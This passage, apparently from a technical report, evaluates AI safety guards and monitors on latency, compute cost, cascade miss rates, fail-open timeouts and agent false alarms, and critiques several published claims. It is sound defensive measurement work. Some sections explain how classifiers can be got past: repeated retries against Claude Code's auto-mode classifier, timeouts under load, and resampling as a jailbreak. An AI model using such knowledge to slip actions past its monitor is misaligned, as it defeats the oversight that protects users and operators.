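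In trials on a shared server, one object detector took a mean of 73 to 76 ms on real images, with a p99 of 96 to 101 ms and a p99.9 of 102 to 105 ms. The p99.9 was about 40% above the mean. A safety layer that has to approve a robot's movements is closer to the driving tasks, while one that screens casual chat is closer to the dashboard.

### Guards that reason before deciding

GuardReasoner is a guard model that writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. *RealGuard* starts from the same trained models but replaces the written reasoning with a few steps of internal computation. These are the times per decision:

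| Model size | GuardReasoner | RealGuard | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 425 ms | 27 ms | 15.7 times |
| 3 billion parameters | 622 ms | 49 ms | 12.6 times |
| 8 billion parameters | 792 ms | 57 ms | 13.9 times |

At the largest size, RealGuard replaced about 269 tokens of written reasoning with an average of 1.6 internal steps, a 167-fold reduction. The time fell much less because RealGuard still has to process the input and generate about 15 tokens for its verdicts.

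The GuardReasoner paper reports 792 ms per input at a batch size of 8, but not the GPU, the load or any percentiles. That figure is probably the time for a whole batch divided by eight. An H100 needs nearly 5 ms to read the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model at the usual 16-bit precision, and it has to read them again for every token it generates. GuardReasoner's 285 tokens would therefore take at least about 1.4 seconds on an H100.

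If the reported times are batch times divided by eight, a user whose request was in the batch would wait about 455 ms for RealGuard and 6.3 seconds for GuardReasoner. In the example with a 500 ms time to first token, RealGuard would then add 91% to that time when run in series, instead of 11%, but would still add no delay when run in parallel. RealGuard's speed-up over GuardReasoner would be the same, since both times are divided by eight.

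Small differences in delay between these guards mean little. A comparison version trained to give verdicts without reasoning took 68 ms at the largest size, longer than RealGuard's 57 ms, although it should need less computation. The 2 ms gap between RealGuard and a rival called CoLaGuard is therefore no reason to prefer either.

Some guards give the verdict first and explain it afterwards. ThinkGuard takes about 38 ms to reach a verdict and another 1,453 ms to write its explanation. An evaluator should check whether the software acts on the verdict immediately or waits for the explanation, because users experience the extra delay only if it waits. *Protect* reports the time to the verdict and the time to the full response separately.

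### Guards for embodied agents

An embodied agent controls a robot or another physical device, and a guard can check its instructions, its plan or each action. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, tested six guards on 300 safe household tasks in a simulator. They divided the average time per task with each guard by the average without it, using two different models to plan the robot's actions. The last column gives the guard's own processing time with GPT-4o as the planner:

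| Guard | Ratio, GPT-4o | Ratio, DeepSeek-V3.2 | Guard's own time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec (coded rules) | 1.03 | just above 1 | 0.00 s |
| Llama Guard and EMBGuard (eight versions) | 0.96–1.15 | 0.91–2.22 | 0.12–0.60 s |
| MADRA (several models debate) | 2.67 | 4.70 | 9.72 s |
| RoboGuard (rules adapted by a language model) | 2.77 | 15.05 | 7.59 s |
| RoboSafe (a language model reasons about each action) | 4.45 | 20.40 | 22.81 s |

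Coded rules took almost no time, while guards that called a language model repeatedly were very slow. Times in seconds are easier to compare than slowdown ratios, which vary greatly between planners, perhaps partly because the same guard adds a larger percentage to a faster agent's running time.

Some ratios are below 1, as if the guard made the agent faster. This can happen because blocked tasks end early, which lowers the average time. Suppose an agent takes 10 seconds per task, and a guard adds 2 seconds but wrongly blocks one task in five after those 2 seconds. The average is 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 2 = 10 seconds, so the ratio is 1 even though completed tasks take 20% longer.

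RoboSafe wrongly blocked 91% of safe tasks with GPT-4o and still took more than four times as long on average. Evaluators should therefore report times for completed and blocked tasks separately.

How long a task runs before it is blocked also matters. When Llama Guard checked the text of an attacker's instruction, it stopped the task after 2% to 6% of the time an unguarded agent would have taken. When it checked the finished plan instead, it stopped the task after 30% to 88% of that time. AgentSpec's checks are almost instantaneous, but its blocks came after 51% to 115% of the unguarded time because it checks individual actions, and the robot had often already carried out some of them.

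### Computation

Computation costs the company money whether or not users notice a delay. The clearest way to measure it is to compare the GPU time needed to serve the same traffic with and without the safety layer. One H100 running the guard from *HaloGuard 2.0* can check about 2,700 tokens per second, so a service that writes a million tokens per second would need about 370 H100s for the guard. The compute overhead is about 18% if the guarded model itself runs on 2,000 H100s, and 74% if it runs on 500.

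The first Constitutional Classifiers added an estimated 23.7% overhead relative to running the guarded model alone. Sharma and colleagues calculated this by applying estimated costs per token to a random sample of Claude.ai queries, assuming that the software was efficient and reused stored results where possible.

Cunningham and colleagues use a different baseline for their four systems:

| System | Computation relative to the older classifiers |
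|---|---|
| Older input and output classifiers | 100% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150% |
| Two-stage system | 27.8% |
| Final system, with a probe | 3.5% |

The paper labels this column "Relative Compute Overhead (%)", which readers could easily mistake for a percentage of the compute used to run the guarded model.

Multiplying 3.5% by 23.7% isn't a valid way to estimate the overhead, even though the result, 0.8%, happens to be close to the roughly 1% that Anthropic announced. The older classifiers in this table are not the ones that had the 23.7% overhead. Sharma and colleagues built both of their classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The rebuilt pair in the table has a smaller output classifier and guards Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Cunningham and colleagues don't report how much computation the pair uses relative to that model.

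The announced 1% is relative to the computation Claude Opus 4 needs, so it can't be applied to other models. If the same safety layer were added to a model that needs a fifth as much computation, the overhead would be about 5%.

The saving also depends on the baseline. The final system uses about 40 times less computation than the single exchange classifier and about 8 times less than the two-stage system. A 100-fold reduction in the same paper was measured in a separate test on stored attack exchanges, where the baseline was running a small classifier on all of them.

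The two-stage system used 5.4 times less computation than the exchange classifier, but only part of that saving comes from the new design. Its updated second-stage classifier by itself used about three times less. The remaining factor of about 1.8 comes from the cascade, in which a classifier that needs less computation screens everything first.

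## How should a latency budget be set, and what accuracy does it cost?

A latency budget is the most delay that a safety layer may add. It should depend on what happens while a person or a machine waits for the check, which differs from one use to another:

| Use | Delay to limit | Effect of a late check |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | Wait for the first text, and pauses after it | The user waits or gives up |
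| Voice | Silence before the reply | The user starts talking again |
| Batch work | Time to finish the whole job | Usually none |
| Agents | Total over all the steps of a task | The task takes longer |
| Vehicle control | The slowest single check | The vehicle has already moved on |

Published claims about acceptable delay often have little support. Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *Safety Sentry*, present a guard for AI agents that takes 1.57 seconds per action. They call this well within the budget of an interactive agent loop, but don't say what that budget is or how it was set. An extra minute on a long task matters far less to someone who left the agent running overnight than to someone watching the screen.

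A developer can measure users' tolerance for delay by adding, for example, 0, 200, 400 or 800 ms to randomly chosen sessions and comparing how many users give up. The classifier should be the same in every group, or differences in refusals will affect the result. For a vehicle, the budget depends on how far it can travel before a check finishes. A car at 108 km/h travels 3 metres in 100 ms, so if the planning software allows only 3 metres, every check has to finish within 100 ms.

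### Dividing the budget between checks

Suppose tests show that a voice assistant can add 300 ms of delay before it speaks. One classifier checks the request, another checks the first sentence of the answer, and each needs a 40 ms round trip to another server. If they run one after the other, the round trips leave 220 ms for the classifiers themselves, perhaps 80 ms for the request and 140 ms for the sentence. If the request check runs while the model takes 500 ms to start its answer, that check adds no delay, and the sentence classifier can take up to 260 ms plus its round trip.

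Each check also needs a limit on how often it can be late. If two checks each meet their time limits on 99% of requests, both may do so on as few as 98%. To guarantee 99% for the pair, the developer can require 99.5% from each. With five checks, each would need 99.8%.

For agents, a latency budget is easier to set by starting with the whole task. If a 40-step task takes 150 seconds and the safety layer is allowed to add 10%, the budget is 15 seconds, or 0.375 seconds per step. If only ten of the steps need a check, each check can take 1.5 seconds.

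### What a cascade costs and misses

A cascade makes a tight budget easier to meet because few items reach the slower classifier. If the first stage costs c₁, the second costs c₂, and a share e of traffic reaches the second, the average cost per item is

c₁ + e × c₂.

In the two-stage system that Cunningham and colleagues tested, the second stage uses about three times as much computation as the first and handles about 10% of traffic. If the first stage uses 1 unit, the total is 1 + 0.10 × 3 = 1.3 units. The first stage therefore accounts for 1 / 1.3, or 77%, which matches the share they report. Running the second stage on all traffic would use 3 units, so these rounded figures imply that the two-stage system cuts computation by a factor of 2.3. The paper's totals imply a factor of 1.8, so the rounded figures are only approximate.

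The first stage accounts for most of the remaining compute. Halving the second stage's compute would save only 12% of the total, while halving the first stage's would save 38%. In the final system, the probe uses almost no compute and passes 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, so the total falls from 1.3 units to about 0.055 × 3 = 0.165. This is roughly an eighth of the earlier total, in line with the reported reduction.

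A cascade also misses any harmful item that either stage misses, because the second stage checks only the items the first one flags. Suppose the first stage has a recall of 98% and the second catches 95% of the harmful items it receives. The cascade then catches 0.98 × 0.95 = 93.1% of harmful items and misses 6.9%, and it would still miss 2% if the second stage were perfect.

The 95% has to be measured on items that the first stage passed to the second. If an evaluator tests the second classifier alone and finds that it misses 5% of all harmful items, the cascade's miss rate could be from 5% to 7%. It is 5% if the second classifier also misses everything the first one misses, and 7% if their misses don't overlap. Running the complete cascade on the test set removes this uncertainty.

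Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives real figures for each stage of a two-stage classifier. Claude Code is a programming agent, and in auto mode the classifier, rather than the user, approves or blocks many of its actions. The first stage gives a one-token verdict and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the same model reasons about the action in the second stage before giving a final verdict.

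| | Harmless actions blocked | Real unauthorised actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |
| Items tested | 10,000 | 52 | 1,000 |

The second stage, which in this design can only clear actions that the first stage flagged, cut false positives by a factor of about 21 but more than doubled the miss rate on both kinds of harmful action. It caught about 96% of the synthetic leaks that reached it, close to the 95% in the example, and about 89% of the real harmful actions that did. The overall miss rate on the real actions was 17%, but with only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 30%.

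The figures don't show whether the cascade is more accurate than its first stage would be with a stricter threshold. To find out, an evaluator would set both to block 0.4% of harmless actions and compare how many harmful actions each one misses.

### Average delay and slow requests

A cascade can greatly reduce the average delay while making the slowest requests slower. Suppose the first stage takes 50 ms and the second takes 800 ms:

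| | Mean | Median | p95 | p99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second classifier on everything | 800 ms | 800 ms | 800 ms | 800 ms |
| Cascade, 10% escalated | 130 ms | 50 ms | 850 ms | 850 ms |
| Cascade, 3% escalated | 74 ms | 50 ms | 50 ms | 850 ms |

If 10% of requests are escalated, mean latency falls to about a sixth of what it was, but the escalated requests take longer than before. If only 3% are escalated, p95 latency no longer reflects the slow requests.

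The delays also fall mostly on the same users, such as biologists whose harmless questions look suspicious. Reporting the delay separately for escalated requests makes this visible.

Escalation rates can change suddenly. If a news story or a wave of attacks raises the rate from 10% to 30%, the average work per request rises only from 1.3 to 1.9 units, but the second stage's load triples. Its queue can then grow quickly, so a load test should include surges in suspicious requests as well as in total traffic.

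### The deadline is part of the classifier

Software can't wait forever for a verdict. When a check runs out of time, a safety layer either fails open, which means that it lets the item through, or fails closed, which means that it blocks it. Let t be the share of checks that time out, m the classifier's miss rate when it finishes, and f its false-positive rate when it finishes. Then

miss rate when failing open = t + (1 − t) × m

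false-positive rate when failing closed = t + (1 − t) × f.

In the first formula, t is the share of checks on harmful items that time out, and in the second it is the share for harmless items. If t is 0.5% and the layer fails open, its miss rate is at least 0.5%, however good the classifier is. If t is 0.5% and the layer fails closed, a false-positive rate of 0.05% rises to about 0.55%, eleven times as high.

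An evaluation without the production deadline will miss these errors, and so will one on an idle server. Consider again a guard that handles one request at a time in exactly 57 ms, with requests arriving at random. Suppose the software waits 300 ms for each verdict and the guard still finishes checks that are already late. If the guard has a miss rate of 5% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% when it answers in time, the results are:

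| Share of time the guard is busy | Checks that time out | Miss rate, failing open | False-positive rate, failing closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.3% | 5.3% | 0.4% |
| 80% | 14% | 18% | 14% |
| 95% | 63% | 65% | 63% |

The classifier and its threshold are the same in every row, so the evaluator needs to test at the highest load the service expects.

A low overall time-out rate can hide a high one for harmful items. Suppose 0.5% of all requests to the cascade time out, all in the second stage. Since that stage receives 10% of traffic, 5% of its checks time out. If harmful items there time out as often as harmless ones, about 4.9% of all harmful items time out, because the first stage sends 98% of them to the second. Failing open would then raise the cascade's miss rate from 6.9% to 11.6%. An evaluator should therefore count time-outs separately for harmful and harmless items.

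Deployed products differ in what they do when a safety check takes too long. In 2024, Microsoft's *Content filtering* said that if the filter in its Azure OpenAI service was down or too slow, the request would complete without filtering. The response then included an error message, which a customer's software had to look for to detect unfiltered answers. Anthropic says that Claude Code instead denies an action if its server returns no verdict because the check timed out.

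Failing closed makes sense for an agent, because the agent can try again and an unchecked action may be impossible to undo. It also makes sense for items that a cascade's first stage has flagged, since these are much more likely than average to be harmful. Failing open may be acceptable for a filter that catches mild insults in a chat service, where an outage would otherwise stop the whole service. Batch work can usually avoid the choice by holding each item until its check finishes. For a vehicle, blocking an action isn't always safe, since stopping suddenly on a motorway can cause a crash. Engineers need to prepare a safe fallback, such as slowing down within the lane, and test it along with the classifier.

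### Delay and errors over many steps

Small delays and low error rates add up when a guard checks every step of a long task. The 4-billion-parameter guard in *Safety Sentry* reads each action an agent proposes and chooses whether to carry it out, ask the user about it or refuse it. Chen and colleagues timed the guard on 277 steps from 50 test cases, with GPT-5.5 as the agent. The agent alone took 3.75 seconds per step, and the check added 1.57 seconds, or 42%.

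Over 40 steps, the checks would add about 63 seconds to a task that takes 150 seconds without them. Llama Guard 3 took 0.15 seconds per step on the same hardware, or 6 seconds over 40 steps. Chen and colleagues describe the additional time as a fraction of a second, but it is 1.42 seconds per step. In return, the user gets a reason for each decision and, when the guard asks for confirmation, a specific question to answer. The guard writes its decision before the reason, so software could save time by starting a permitted action as soon as the decision appears.

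False alarms accumulate over a task's steps too. If the false alarm rate is 0.5% per step and the steps are independent, a harmless 40-step task has about an 18% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.995^40). To interrupt no more than 5% of such tasks, the rate would have to be about 0.13% per step.

The measured rate for *Safety Sentry* is much higher than 0.5%. It asked the user unnecessarily on 5.05% of the steps it should have carried out, and on 16.5% in an email service absent from its training. At 5.05%, about 87% of harmless 40-step tasks would be interrupted at least once, and the average task would be interrupted twice. The rate may be lower in ordinary work, because everyday tasks probably contain more routine actions than the main test, in which the guard should have carried out only 38% of the steps without asking.

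Steps in a real task aren't independent. A guard that wrongly questions one database query may question the next ten, so false alarms affect fewer tasks but interrupt some of them many times. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by setting the threshold for whole tasks, based on the highest score in each harmless calibration task and the same kind of calculation as conformal risk control. With 99 tasks and a 5% limit on the share of harmless tasks that trigger an alarm, the threshold is the 95th-lowest of these scores, so at most four of the 99 tasks exceed it.

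As with other conformal methods, the limit holds only for similar tasks. DreamGuard raised false alarms on 3.7% of new harmless tasks from the same benchmark. With the same thresholds, the rate on three other benchmarks ranged from 9.8% to 29.4%.

The effect of a false alarm depends on what happens next. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent receives the reason for a block and usually finds another way to continue, so a false positive typically leads to one retry. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) says that the software returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. This limit also affects how many chances an agent has to get an unauthorised action past the classifier. If the classifier misses 17% of unauthorised actions and an agent tries the same thing in three different ways, there is a 43% chance that at least one attempt gets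 through, assuming the attempts are independent. The real chance may be lower, since the classifier is likely to catch similar attempts for the same reason. Tests should allow the agent as many retries as the product does.

Asking a person takes longer, and the person may not notice the danger. If someone needs 30 seconds to answer each question, two unnecessary questions add about as much time to a 40-step task as all of *Safety Sentry*'s checks. In a study that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests for permission. They rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked it 89% of the time. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

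The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, and Anthropic sells the product that did better. These caveats don't explain the decline within sessions as easily. That decline suggests that each unnecessary question makes people less likely to catch the next real problem, so false alarms can increase misses.

### Choosing between systems

A system is on the accuracy-delay frontier if no other system is at least as fast and at least as accurate, and better in one of the two. Lin and colleagues compared seven guards on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the data that an agent reads. Recall and false-positive rates are per task, and times are averages per check:

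| Guard | F1 | Recall | False-positive rate | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamGuard | 74.9% | 76.9% | 29.4% | 0.034 s |
| TRACES | 46.6% | 35.0% | 20.0% | 0.106 s |
| PolicyGuard | 47.3% | 36.8% | 24.7% | 0.128 s |
| Llama Guard 4 | 78.3% | 67.4% | 6.3% | 0.446 s |
| AgentDoG 1.5 | 80.0% | 76.6% | 19.6% | 1.182 s |
| GuardAgent | 63.8% | 57.8% | 30.6% | 7.029 s |
| SafePred | 48.8% | 33.5% | 5.1% | 8.012 s |

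DreamGuard, Llama Guard 4 and AgentDoG 1.5 offer the best trade-offs between F1 score and time. Each of the other four is slower and has a lower F1 score than at least one of these. Two of those four, GuardAgent and SafePred, take seconds per check, so a longer delay doesn't guarantee better accuracy.

DreamGuard and AgentDoG have almost the same recall, but DreamGuard raises false alarms on 50% more harmless tasks, a difference that F1 doesn't show clearly. A buyer should first rule out the guards that exceed the latency budget, then those with too many false positives, and choose the remaining guard with the highest recall. With limits of 0.5 seconds and 10% false positives, only Llama Guard 4 qualifies. With limits of 2 seconds and 20%, AgentDoG is the better choice. With a limit of 0.1 seconds, only DreamGuard is fast enough, and a buyer who can't accept its false-positive rate would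 have to adjust its threshold and test it again.

The order of the guards can change with the task. On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, Llama Guard 4 caught 16.3% of harmful tasks, while DreamGuard caught 74.2% with a false-positive rate of 13.6%. Lin and colleagues built DreamGuard themselves, and they report average times, which don't show how often each guard would miss a deadline. A buyer should repeat the comparison on their own tasks, at the service's real load.

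Latency can also grow with task length. DreamGuard updates a fixed-size summary after each step, while some other guards reread the whole history, which takes longer as the task goes on. Such a guard may meet its budget on five-step tests but exceed it by the fortieth step of a longer task.

### Spending more time on high-stakes actions

A safety layer doesn't have to spend the same time on every action. Anthropic lets Claude Code read files and edit those inside the project folder without waiting for the classifier, because reading changes nothing and users can review edits through version control. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to the classifier. Checking only ten of 40 steps with a classifier as slow as *Safety Sentry*'s adds about 16 seconds instead of 63.

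A rough calculation can show when a slower check is worthwhile. Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, and the slower check catches an additional 10% of harmful actions. It prevents one harmful action for every 100,000 actions checked. If that action would destroy a database worth $100,000, the slower check saves an average of $1 per action. A delay of 1.42 seconds costs about 4 cents of a programmer's time at $100 an hour, so the slower check is worth it. If the harm would cost only $100, the average saving is a tenth of a cent per action, and the faster check is better.

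This approach depends on sorting actions correctly. If 3% of harmful actions fall into the group that skips the check, the layer's miss rate is at least 3%, however accurate the classifier is. An evaluator should therefore include the unchecked actions in the test and count any harmful ones as misses.

Developers can also make a guard more cautious about high-stakes actions without making each check slower. Unless refusal is the most likely choice, *Safety Sentry* compares the probabilities it gives to carrying out the action and asking the user. It carries out the action if

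p(carry out) / (p(carry out) + p(ask))

reaches a threshold. Chen and colleagues found the threshold that gave the lowest sum of unnecessary and missed questions for three services. It was 0.78 for a password manager, 0.50 for a database and 0.38 for a customer-support system. These values give both kinds of error equal weight. For a password manager, where one wrong action could expose every account, a developer would probably want a threshold above 0.78 and accept more questions.

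## How should results be reported, and how can a published claim be checked?

Readers can check a published error rate only if the developer gives the counts behind it and the conditions of the test. Most of this fits on one page. This form contains results for an invented classifier:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | Fraud and malware policy 3.2; classifier build of 4 August |
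| Threshold | 0.62, fixed on 1 September using separate data, before the test |
| Misses, with 95% intervals | Fraud: 3 of 400 (0.2% to 2.2%). Malware: 9 of 400 (1.0% to 4.2%) |
| Source and novelty of items | 600 written for this test, 200 from public sets; two attack families absent from development |
| Judge | A language model, checked against people on 300 answers: sensitivity 141 of 150, specificity 147 of 150 |
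| Attackers | Six experts, 240 hours in total, saw only final outputs; two successful attacks |
| Harmless traffic | 31 of 50,000 sampled requests wrongly blocked (0.04% to 0.09%) |
| Added delay | p50 40 ms, p95 70 ms, p99 210 ms, on one H100 at the busiest hour's load |
| Time-outs | Blocks after 300 ms; 0.1% of checks at that load |
| Funding and testing | The developer paid; an outside laboratory chose the items and ran the test |

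The raw counts matter most because readers can calculate rates and intervals from them. A miss rate of 0% reported without counts could mean no misses in 20 items or in 20,000. The date the developer set the threshold shows whether they could have fitted it to the test items. The developer should also list any earlier runs on the same items, because someone who runs a test ten times can publish only the best result.

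### Checking COGNIT-Guard

*COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026) describes a classifier for Chinese-language questions about law and compliance, many of which mention crimes for legitimate reasons. It is a cascade in which a fast classifier on an ordinary processor classifies the prompts on which its confidence is high and passes the rest to a 322-million-parameter model on a Huawei AI accelerator. The paper's main results are 98.85% accuracy on 607 unseen prompts and a 95th-percentile latency of 23.44 ms.

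Chen gives the raw counts, so readers can calculate exact intervals in the same way as for the red-teaming results earlier, but with the binomial distribution:

| | Count | Rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations missed | 6 of 369 | 1.63% | 0.60% to 3.51% |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 1 of 238 | 0.42% | 0.01% to 2.32% |

The paper reports intervals for accuracy and the false-positive rate but not for the miss rate. The true miss rate could plausibly be twice the reported one.

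Chen also found 28 violations in both the training and test files and reported results with and without them. The model caught all 28, so including them would have lowered the miss rate to 1.51%. Chen removed only exact copies, so paraphrases of training prompts may remain in the test file.

Chen built both the classifier and the test set, and the training and test prompts come from the same collection. The model did much worse on SafetyBench, a public benchmark. It classified 1,193 of 2,100 questions correctly (57%) and flagged 380 of the 1,406 safe ones, which implies that it missed 527 of the 694 unsafe ones (76%). Adding more general examples to the training data lowered the miss rate to about 66% and raised accuracy to 65%, but a classifier that called every question safe would have been 67% accurate. Chen converted SafetyBench's multiple-choice questions into safe and unsafe items,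 which may explain part of the drop.

The collection includes disguised attacks by red-teamers, but nobody adapted attacks to this classifier.

The main error rates and the 23.44 ms both describe the accelerator model running alone on every prompt. On the full set of 635 prompts, at the threshold Chen chose for deployment, the cascade had an accuracy of 97.32% and a false-positive rate of 2.52%. It had 11 misses and 6 false alarms, compared with 6 misses and 1 false alarm for the accelerator model alone.

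In a live trial on 130 prompts, the cascade missed one of 82 violations and flagged none of 48 harmless prompts. The paper reports this as a false-positive rate of 0.00%, but a system with a true rate of 2.52% would have a 29% chance of flagging none of the 48.

| Timed path | Mean | p95 |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator model alone, after warm-up | 21.77 ms | 23.44 ms |
| Complete cascade, live trial | 41.63 ms | 76.25 ms |

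Chen describes 50 ms as a typical limit for this kind of check. The cascade's mean is within that limit, but its p95 is not. The accelerator model's times leave out the 28.80 ms it takes to pass a request to the accelerator. Including that step would raise the model's mean to about 51 ms. Only seven of the 130 live prompts (5.4%) went to the accelerator, so the p95 falls at the boundary between fast and slow requests, and one more or one fewer slow request could change it noticeably. Chen sent requests one at a time, so these times don't measure latency on a busy service.

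The results therefore support a narrower claim than the one in the abstract. On 607 prompts from the same collection as its training data, the accelerator model missed 6 of 369 violations and flagged 1 of 238 harmless prompts. The test did not include attackers who adapted to the model.

### Checking a claim of 100% effectiveness

Rapidflare sells AI agents that answer technical questions about electronics, including in public chat channels. In *How We Built a 100% Effective Multi-Layer Safety Filter*, the company says its system correctly handled all 940 items it was tested on from ToxiGen, a public dataset for measuring how well software detects toxic statements about groups of people.

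The input classifier blocked 926 of the 940 harmful statements. The other 14 reached the agent, which found nothing relevant in the customer's documents and steered the user back to the customer's products. Rapidflare counts these 14 as caught by later layers. That is fair if the goal is to avoid harmful answers, but no later layer flagged the statements as harmful.

The test can't show how well the classifier detects toxic content, because the classifier also blocks anything off-topic. Statements about religion or disability are off-topic for an electronics company. A filter that recognised only questions about the customer's products could block nearly all of ToxiGen even if it couldn't detect hate speech. The post's examples of correct verdicts include blocking "I am not a fan of the salsa music".

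Rapidflare's post doesn't report how many of the 940 items were harmful, so readers can't calculate a miss rate. It claims zero false positives in the subtitle but "near-zero" in the results table, and gives no count for either. It also describes detecting jailbreaks and planted instructions, but gives no counts for those.

The claim of zero added delay is plausible, since the classifier takes 100 to 200 ms and runs while the agent starts up. But the post doesn't report latency percentiles or the load during measurement. The system also fails open, so its miss rate could be higher under heavy load.

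At most, the data show that in one customer's configuration, the input filter blocked 926 of 940 ToxiGen items and Rapidflare saw no harmful or off-topic answers to the other 14. If the items are independent, the 95% upper bound on the rate of such answers is 0.32%, but only for similar messages sent to the same configuration.

A better test would use harmful messages that mention the customer's products, along with harmless technical questions that sound alarming, such as why a battery exploded. A filter that only checks the topic would do badly on the harmful messages.

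### When two attack success rates are comparable

Red-teaming studies often report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack works. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions for using these rates to compare systems or attack methods. The rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and each test must measure its quantity accurately (measurement validity).

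They give an example of a comparison without conceptual coherence. An earlier paper tested two jailbreak methods on the same model and reported success rates of 89% and 31%. For the first method, the researchers generated 392 answers to each request and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, while for the second they generated only one answer to each request. If each answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 independent attempts have a 98% chance of producing at least one harmful answer. The difference in success rates could therefore be due mostly to the number of attempts.

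Repeating a harmful request can be an effective attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best jailbreak in an earlier study of that model had a success rate of 88%, although the two studies used different judges. Evaluators should give every system and method the same number of attempts per request and include plain repetition as a baseline.

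A rate can also be invalid because the test requests aren't harmful. One set of 160 supposedly forbidden requests includes a question about using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the set's ten requests about political activities.

The judge can also skew the comparison, even if it is equally accurate on both systems. In one of their examples, attacks succeed half the time on both systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. The measured success rates are 46% and 60% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems. This is another reason to calibrate the judge separately for each system.

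Results also depend on how attackers develop their prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, without its production classifiers, safely refused 98.2% of a fixed set of jailbreak prompts about severe biological risks. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 10.3%. But the attackers that wrote the prompts had instructions to defeat earlier GPT models, so the older models' low scores are unsurprising, as OpenAI acknowledges. A fair comparison would require new attacks developed against each model with the same effort.

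FAR.AI's random attacks come closer to meeting the conditions, because FAR.AI assembled and judged them in the same way for every model.

### Comparing classifiers on the same items

Two classifiers are easiest to compare when both are run on the same items. McNemar's test uses only the items that exactly one classifier gets right, because the rest don't help to distinguish them. If the classifiers are equally good, either one is equally likely to be right on each of these items. The test calculates how likely a split at least as uneven as the observed one would be in that case.

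Suppose classifier A misses 20 of 1,000 harmful items and classifier B misses 10 of the same 1,000. The strength of the evidence depends on how much their misses overlap:

| Overlap | Missed only by A | Missed only by B | Chance of a split this uneven |
|---|---|---|---|
| A also missed everything B missed | 10 | 0 | 0.2% |
| No misses in common | 20 | 10 | 10% |

The miss rates are 2% and 1% in both rows, but only the first row is strong evidence that B is better. If a developer publishes the verdict on each item, even without the items' text, others can make this calculation.

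An evaluator should run the test separately on harmful and harmless items. Chen used it on all 607 prompts together, comparing the accelerator model with an older kind of classifier based on word frequencies and decision trees. The usual formula for the test statistic is

(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c),

where b and c are the numbers of items that only one or only the other classifier got wrong. The older classifier made 28 errors and the accelerator model made 7, so b − c is 21. The reported statistic of 14.81 then implies that b + c is 27, so only the older classifier was wrong on 24 items and only the accelerator model on 3.

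The older classifier missed 14 violations and raised 14 false alarms, while the accelerator model missed 6 and raised 1. Those totals leave only two possibilities for how the prompts that just one classifier got wrong were split between the two. Among the violations, the split was either 11 to 3 or 10 to 2, and fair coin flips would produce a split at least that uneven about 6% or 4% of the time. Among the harmless prompts, it was either 13 to 0 or 14 to 1, which would happen at most 0.1% of the time. The evidence that the accelerator model raises fewer false alarms is therefore strong, but the evidence that it misses fewer violations is borderline, a difference the combined test doesn't show.

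### The Artificial Analysis benchmark

Independent benchmarks can run many classifiers on the same items. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* compares guard models on 7,232 prompts from three public datasets. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, produced it in partnership with the chipmaker NVIDIA, which makes several of the guards tested. Artificial Analysis says it carried out the analysis independently.

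Artificial Analysis is unusually open about its method. It publishes the instructions it gave the guards and reports recall and specificity as well as F1. A reader could repeat most of the test to check the results.

The main ranking, an average of three F1 scores, is harder to interpret. About 7% of the prompts in one dataset, ToxicChat, are toxic, while 44% of those in XSTest are unsafe. A guard with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate on both would have an F1 of about 0.70 on ToxicChat and 0.92 on XSTest. The average also weights the three datasets equally, although ToxicChat has 11 times as many prompts as XSTest.

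All three datasets date from 2023 or 2024, so newer guards may have been trained on them. The Allen Institute for AI made both the guard WildGuard and one of the datasets, WildGuardTest, which could give its guard an advantage. Some guards need a written policy at run time, and Artificial Analysis wrote one for each of them. The policy for ShieldGemma covers more than the guard's four advertised categories, so a low score might be due more to the policy than to the guard.

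The Artificial Analysis benchmark tests only prompts, with no answers and no adaptive attackers. The published delay is an average over 450 prompts, sent one at a time to an otherwise idle server. The exception is OpenAI's moderation service, which Artificial Analysis had to measure over the internet, so its delay isn't comparable with the others. The benchmark is useful for choosing a few guards, but a buyer still needs to test them on its own traffic and under its own load.

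### What system cards disclose

A system card is a report that a developer publishes about a model's abilities, risks and safeguards. The Astra card explains the design of OpenAI's misuse monitor in some detail. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and passes those that do to a model that reasons about whether to block the answer. In higher-risk uses, another classifier monitors Astra's activations and can pause the answer while a separate check determines whether it is harmful.

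OpenAI tests the two stages of the cascade together, so it doesn't have to combine their separate miss rates. Experts checked the test cases, which include borderline conversations from real traffic, cases from OpenAI's investigators and synthetic examples. Because OpenAI deliberately chose difficult cases, the results don't estimate how often the monitor makes errors on ordinary traffic.

The card also reports an outside test by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, of the model and its safeguards together:

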